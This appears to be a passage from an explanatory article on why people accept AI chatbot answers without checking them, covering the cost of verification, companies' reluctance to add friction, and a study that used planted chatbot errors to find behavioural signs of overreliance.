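Checking takes users' own time and effort, even when the benefit goes to someone else, such as a doctor's patient or the readers of a report. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people have limited time and attention and may accept an answer unchecked when a task demands more than they can give. For someone with a deadline, a compulsory step may take minutes away from checking something more important.

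Companies also have a reason to avoid features that slow users down. In the chat records that Chen and colleagues analysed, people asked slightly fewer further questions after long waits. A company that added delays could lose users to a faster rival, and it would never have heard about most of the errors the delays prevented. Hospitals and employers may be better placed to require checks, because they bear some of the consequences of a mistake and can give staff time to check.

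A less disruptive approach is to interrupt people only when they seem likely to accept an error. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Participants who adopted more of the errors tended to skip the instructions and copy whole sections, while those who adopted fewer errors read the task carefully and edited what they pasted.

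An interface could respond to a hurried copy and paste by showing the source for the riskiest claim. The researchers propose such selective interventions but present their study only as a first step towards them. Copying a whole answer can be sensible when the answer is right. Some of the people who accepted planted errors had already stopped to think and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but they needed evidence from outside the chatbot.
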